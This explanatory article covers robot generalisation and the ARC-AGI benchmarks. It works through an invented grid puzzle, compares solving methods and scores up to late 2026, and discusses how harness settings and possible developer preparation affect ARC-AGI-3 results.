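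One of RT-2's best-known demonstrations shows the difference between choosing a suitable object and knowing how to use it. Asked for something that could serve as a hammer, a version of the model that first wrote out a plan chose a rock, a sensible choice that nobody had put in the robot data. But the robot only had to pick the rock up, which it already knew how to do. Hammering in a nail would have required a movement it had never learned.

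A new object can also require a robot to adapt a familiar skill slightly. In a tabletop test, where the robot had learned to push small blocks, RT-2 identified the correct object and went to it but could not control how it moved. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana was hard to steer because the robot pushed it far from its centre of mass.

Developers can usually add a skill by providing demonstrations. Google DeepMind reported that with at most 100 demonstrations of each task, Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight new short tasks. This is fairly quick learning, but a person still has to know that the skill is needed and show the robot how to perform it, so it is not what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation.

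Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the company's model can perform tasks absent from its training data, including using new kitchen appliances, and shows "the first signs of compositional generalization" by recombining skills from different tasks. In one test, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it succeeded 80% of the time, which the company says matched experienced human operators on their first attempt at the task with that robot.

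The model had already learned to fold T-shirts from other robots, so only the body was new. The transfer is impressive because arms of a different length and shape need different movements to make the same fold, but the model did not invent a skill. Using the new appliances comes closer to that. An air fryer might require pulling out a basket, filling it and turning a dial. The model could have learned each step elsewhere, but the order would be new. No outside group appears to have repeated either test.

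The Decoder reports that users can also teach π0.7 new tasks by talking it through them. This resembles how a user taught SHRDLU to build a steeple. The robot does the pulling and turning, but the person has already worked out which of these the unfamiliar machine needs.

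## ARC-AGI, a test whose tasks are unknown to the developer

The engineers behind π0.7 knew what an air fryer was, even if nobody had trained their robot to use one. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires a task that is also new to the developers. Chollet published the first version of his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. There are now three versions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, and in all three the tasks used for official scores are secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the test. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

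A secret task would be unfair if it required facts that the system had no chance to learn. The tasks therefore rely only on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people have from early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with small numbers and simple geometry, such as symmetry, inside and outside. The tasks contain no words and no pictures of real things. Developers know in advance what kinds of parts a task may contain, but not how the parts will fit together, so ARC-AGI is close to a direct test of the reply from shared parts.

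### A grid task by hand

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. In this smaller, invented task, B is blue, R red, G green, Y yellow and a dot is an empty cell:

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

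Input     B B . . .     R . . . .     . . . . R
          B B . . R     . . . . B     Y Y Y . .
          . . . . .     . G G . .     . . Y . .
          . . G . .     . G . . .     . . . . B

Output    B B . . .     . . . . .     ?
          B B . . .     . . . . .
          . . . . .     . G G . .
          . . . . .     . G . . .
```

1. In the first example only the blue square survives. The rule could be to keep whatever is blue, whatever is at the top left, whatever is square, or whatever is largest.
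2. In the second example the blue cell disappears, and so does the object at the top left. The green survivor is not a square. Of the four rules, only "keep the largest object" still fits.
3. In the test grid the largest object is the yellow one, so the answer keeps the yellow cells and erases the red and the blue.

The rule "Keep anything bigger than one cell" also fits both examples and gives the same answer here. Neither example contains yellow, so a rule that listed colours would not cover the test grid, but a rule about size does because every object has a size.

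### Handcrafted operations and learned ones

A programmer can approach these tasks by writing a library of operations, such as splitting a grid into objects, picking the largest, erasing the rest, or reflecting the grid. A search program then tries combinations until one turns every example input into its output. The invented task needs a sequence of about three operations. With 100 operations in the library, there are a million sequences of three, 100 million of four and 10 billion of five, so the search soon runs out of time on longer rules. It also fails if the library lacks an operation the rule needs.

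The winner of the first public contest, held in 2020 with 913 teams, used a search of this sort and solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the third version of the test. Similar programs dominated for the next three years. The score is low, but it shows that a program with a fixed specification can solve some tasks that its author had not seen when writing its operations.

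Learned systems overtook these programs in 2024 through *test-time training*, in which a network goes on learning after it receives the test. In outline:

1. Developers train a network on many other grid puzzles.
2. The network receives a new task. The program holds back one of the examples to serve as a practice question.
3. It makes more practice questions by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping their colours.
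4. It adjusts the network's weights until the network does better on the practice questions.
5. The network answers the real question, and the program restores the old weights before the next task.

The invented task has only two examples, but eight orientations and ten colour swaps would turn them into 160. These changes reflect some human knowledge, because swapping colours teaches the network that rules seldom depend on a particular colour. But nobody has to write an operation for picking the largest object.

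Test-time training reached 53.5% on the hidden tasks in the 2024 contest. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5%. A system called CompressARC skipped step 1 and trained on a single puzzle at a time, with no other data. ARC Prize puts its score at about 20–34%. So if the sets of tasks were equally hard, a network could do at least as well as the handcrafted search even without practice on similar puzzles.

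Large language models that write out their reasoning then improved much faster. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough", as *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts before arguing that o3 was nevertheless not AGI. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but often requires several rules at once. A typical task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. In November 2026 the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, its table of current scores, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6.2:

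| Year | System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | Search over handcrafted operations | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | Best prize-winning entry | Test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Reasoning in words | 87.5% | – |
| 2025 | Contest winner, from Nvidia | Generated puzzles and test-time training | – | 24% |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Reasoning in words | 98.5% | 95.8% |

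The contest entries had to run on limited computing power, so the table does not compare methods on equal terms.

ARC Prize suspects the recent scores overstate how well models handle new tasks. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles would differ much from something in the training data. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says this has probably happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. ARC-AGI's data files number the colours this way, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or the numbering.

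This shows that the model knew the test's format. It is weaker evidence of mass practice, because the public tasks have been online since 2019 and the model could have learned the numbering from them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The picture changes only when the player moves, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is an easy introduction to the game, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

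The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics from the public ones.

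Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by at least two of the ten people who tried it, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score for a level depends on how many moves the system needs:

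level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among testers who completed the level. If that figure is 10, a system that needs 20 moves scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. Squaring the ratio of human moves to system moves penalises a system that tries moves blindly until something works. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number of moves, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. The ratio is capped at 1.15 so that a lucky shortcut on one level can't dominate the result.

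Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose a system matches the human on level 1, needs twice as many moves on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

although it completed three levels out of five. A low score can therefore hide a fair amount of success. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

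### From below 1% to almost 100%

The best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Simpler systems had scored higher in a 2025 contest on early versions of the games. The winner, which scored 12.58% on three hidden games, used a small network to predict which moves would change the picture, and explored the possibilities until it happened on a solution. The two scores are not directly comparable because the games were different.

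In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 games played by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively on the hidden games. One common failure was to identify how the parts of a game worked but not the whole, which matches the theorems about unseen combinations, where knowing the parts is not enough. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 soon found that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but never found that it had to line up the container first to copy the picture in the corner.

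The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, because the two loosely resembled each other, and it wasted its moves on that theory. In other runs, models interpreted games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Unlike a closed-set classifier, a language model can answer "I don't know this game", but in these runs the models often chose the nearest familiar label.

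The scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's own |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | ARC Prize's own |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize's own |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's own |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's own (Standard) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
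| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not given |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November. ARC Prize does not name the harness for these scores, but it lists Astra at its higher figure, so the other two scores may come from similar adapters. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would master the games by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they apparently did so by November.

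ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. Opus 4.7 had failed to do this with the paint.

Astra was less efficient in cost. The score counts moves in the game and ignores computation, but the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115–140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game.

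### What the harness contributes

A *harness* is the software that shows a model each new picture, passes its move to the game and determines what it can remember. Handcrafted harnesses can contain a lot of human insight. For example, ARC Prize has published one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves.

A team at Duke University built a more general harness, which let a model run short programs to search its record of past moves. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, and 0% on another, BP35. Without it, the model scored 0% on both. The team had designed the harness around three other games and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time. The result therefore seems to show that the harness's strategy carried over to one new game and not to another, which is a good reason to distrust a high score on a few chosen games. The Decoder's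 *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* instead presents TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, and ARC Prize likewise concludes that such harnesses do not carry over from seen games to unseen ones.

In July, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize's harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 pictures of 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells each. OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and the other, *compaction*, to summarise old messages before they were lost.

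With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Its official score of 7.8% and Opus 5's score of 30.2% both come from the hidden games, which are harder, so neither is directly comparable with the 38.3%, which does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this was acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

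ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in September with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the medium setting, it scored 38.6% and 98.4%, respectively.

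In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, a very large improvement in two months. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

Whether the model deserves credit for the higher figure depends on whether the games should test memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, lists memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, so one could object that the adapter supplies one of the abilities being tested. But the human testers also remembered their own reasoning, the adapter contains no advice about the games, and any developer can use the same settings. It seems reasonable to credit the model and adapter together with 99.9%, since customers would also use them together, and to keep 62.7% for comparing models under identical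 conditions.

TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This does not fit the idea that the adapter helps mainly by preserving reasoning, because there should have been little reasoning to preserve at that setting. Compaction may matter more, or the model may be able to reason well enough in its visible replies. Astra may also have practised enough similar games to play new ones without much deliberation.

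### Whether the developers had prepared for the games

ARC Prize wants its official scores to come from models that nobody has specially prepared for the test. It can keep the hidden games secret, but it cannot inspect what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train on. A developer who has seen 25 public games could generate thousands of others with the same grid, keys and style. A model trained on these might do well on the hidden games because its developer had anticipated the sort of thing they contain, like the engineer who wrote a braking rule with kangaroos in mind.

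Some of the scores are at least consistent with this. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on the games. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% respectively. If high scores on the puzzles reflected a general ability to handle new tasks, the models would probably do better on the games. However, exploring a game requires abilities that a fixed puzzle does not, and the squared score exaggerates the difference.

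Practice on the public games alone would probably not be enough. ARC Prize runs a separate contest in 2026 for systems whose makers publish their code. One of the three winners of its first milestone prize found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones. The deadline for the second milestone was 30 September, and ARC Prize does not appear to have announced the contest's final results by late November.

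OpenAI's July article offers some evidence from outside the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. This is a useful test because OpenAI did not design the game and the model could not have read about people playing it. But the game is a sequel to one that had been popular for years, so only part of it was new to the model.

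OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and according to TNW, the company declared the AGI era based on the score. ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call it AGI.
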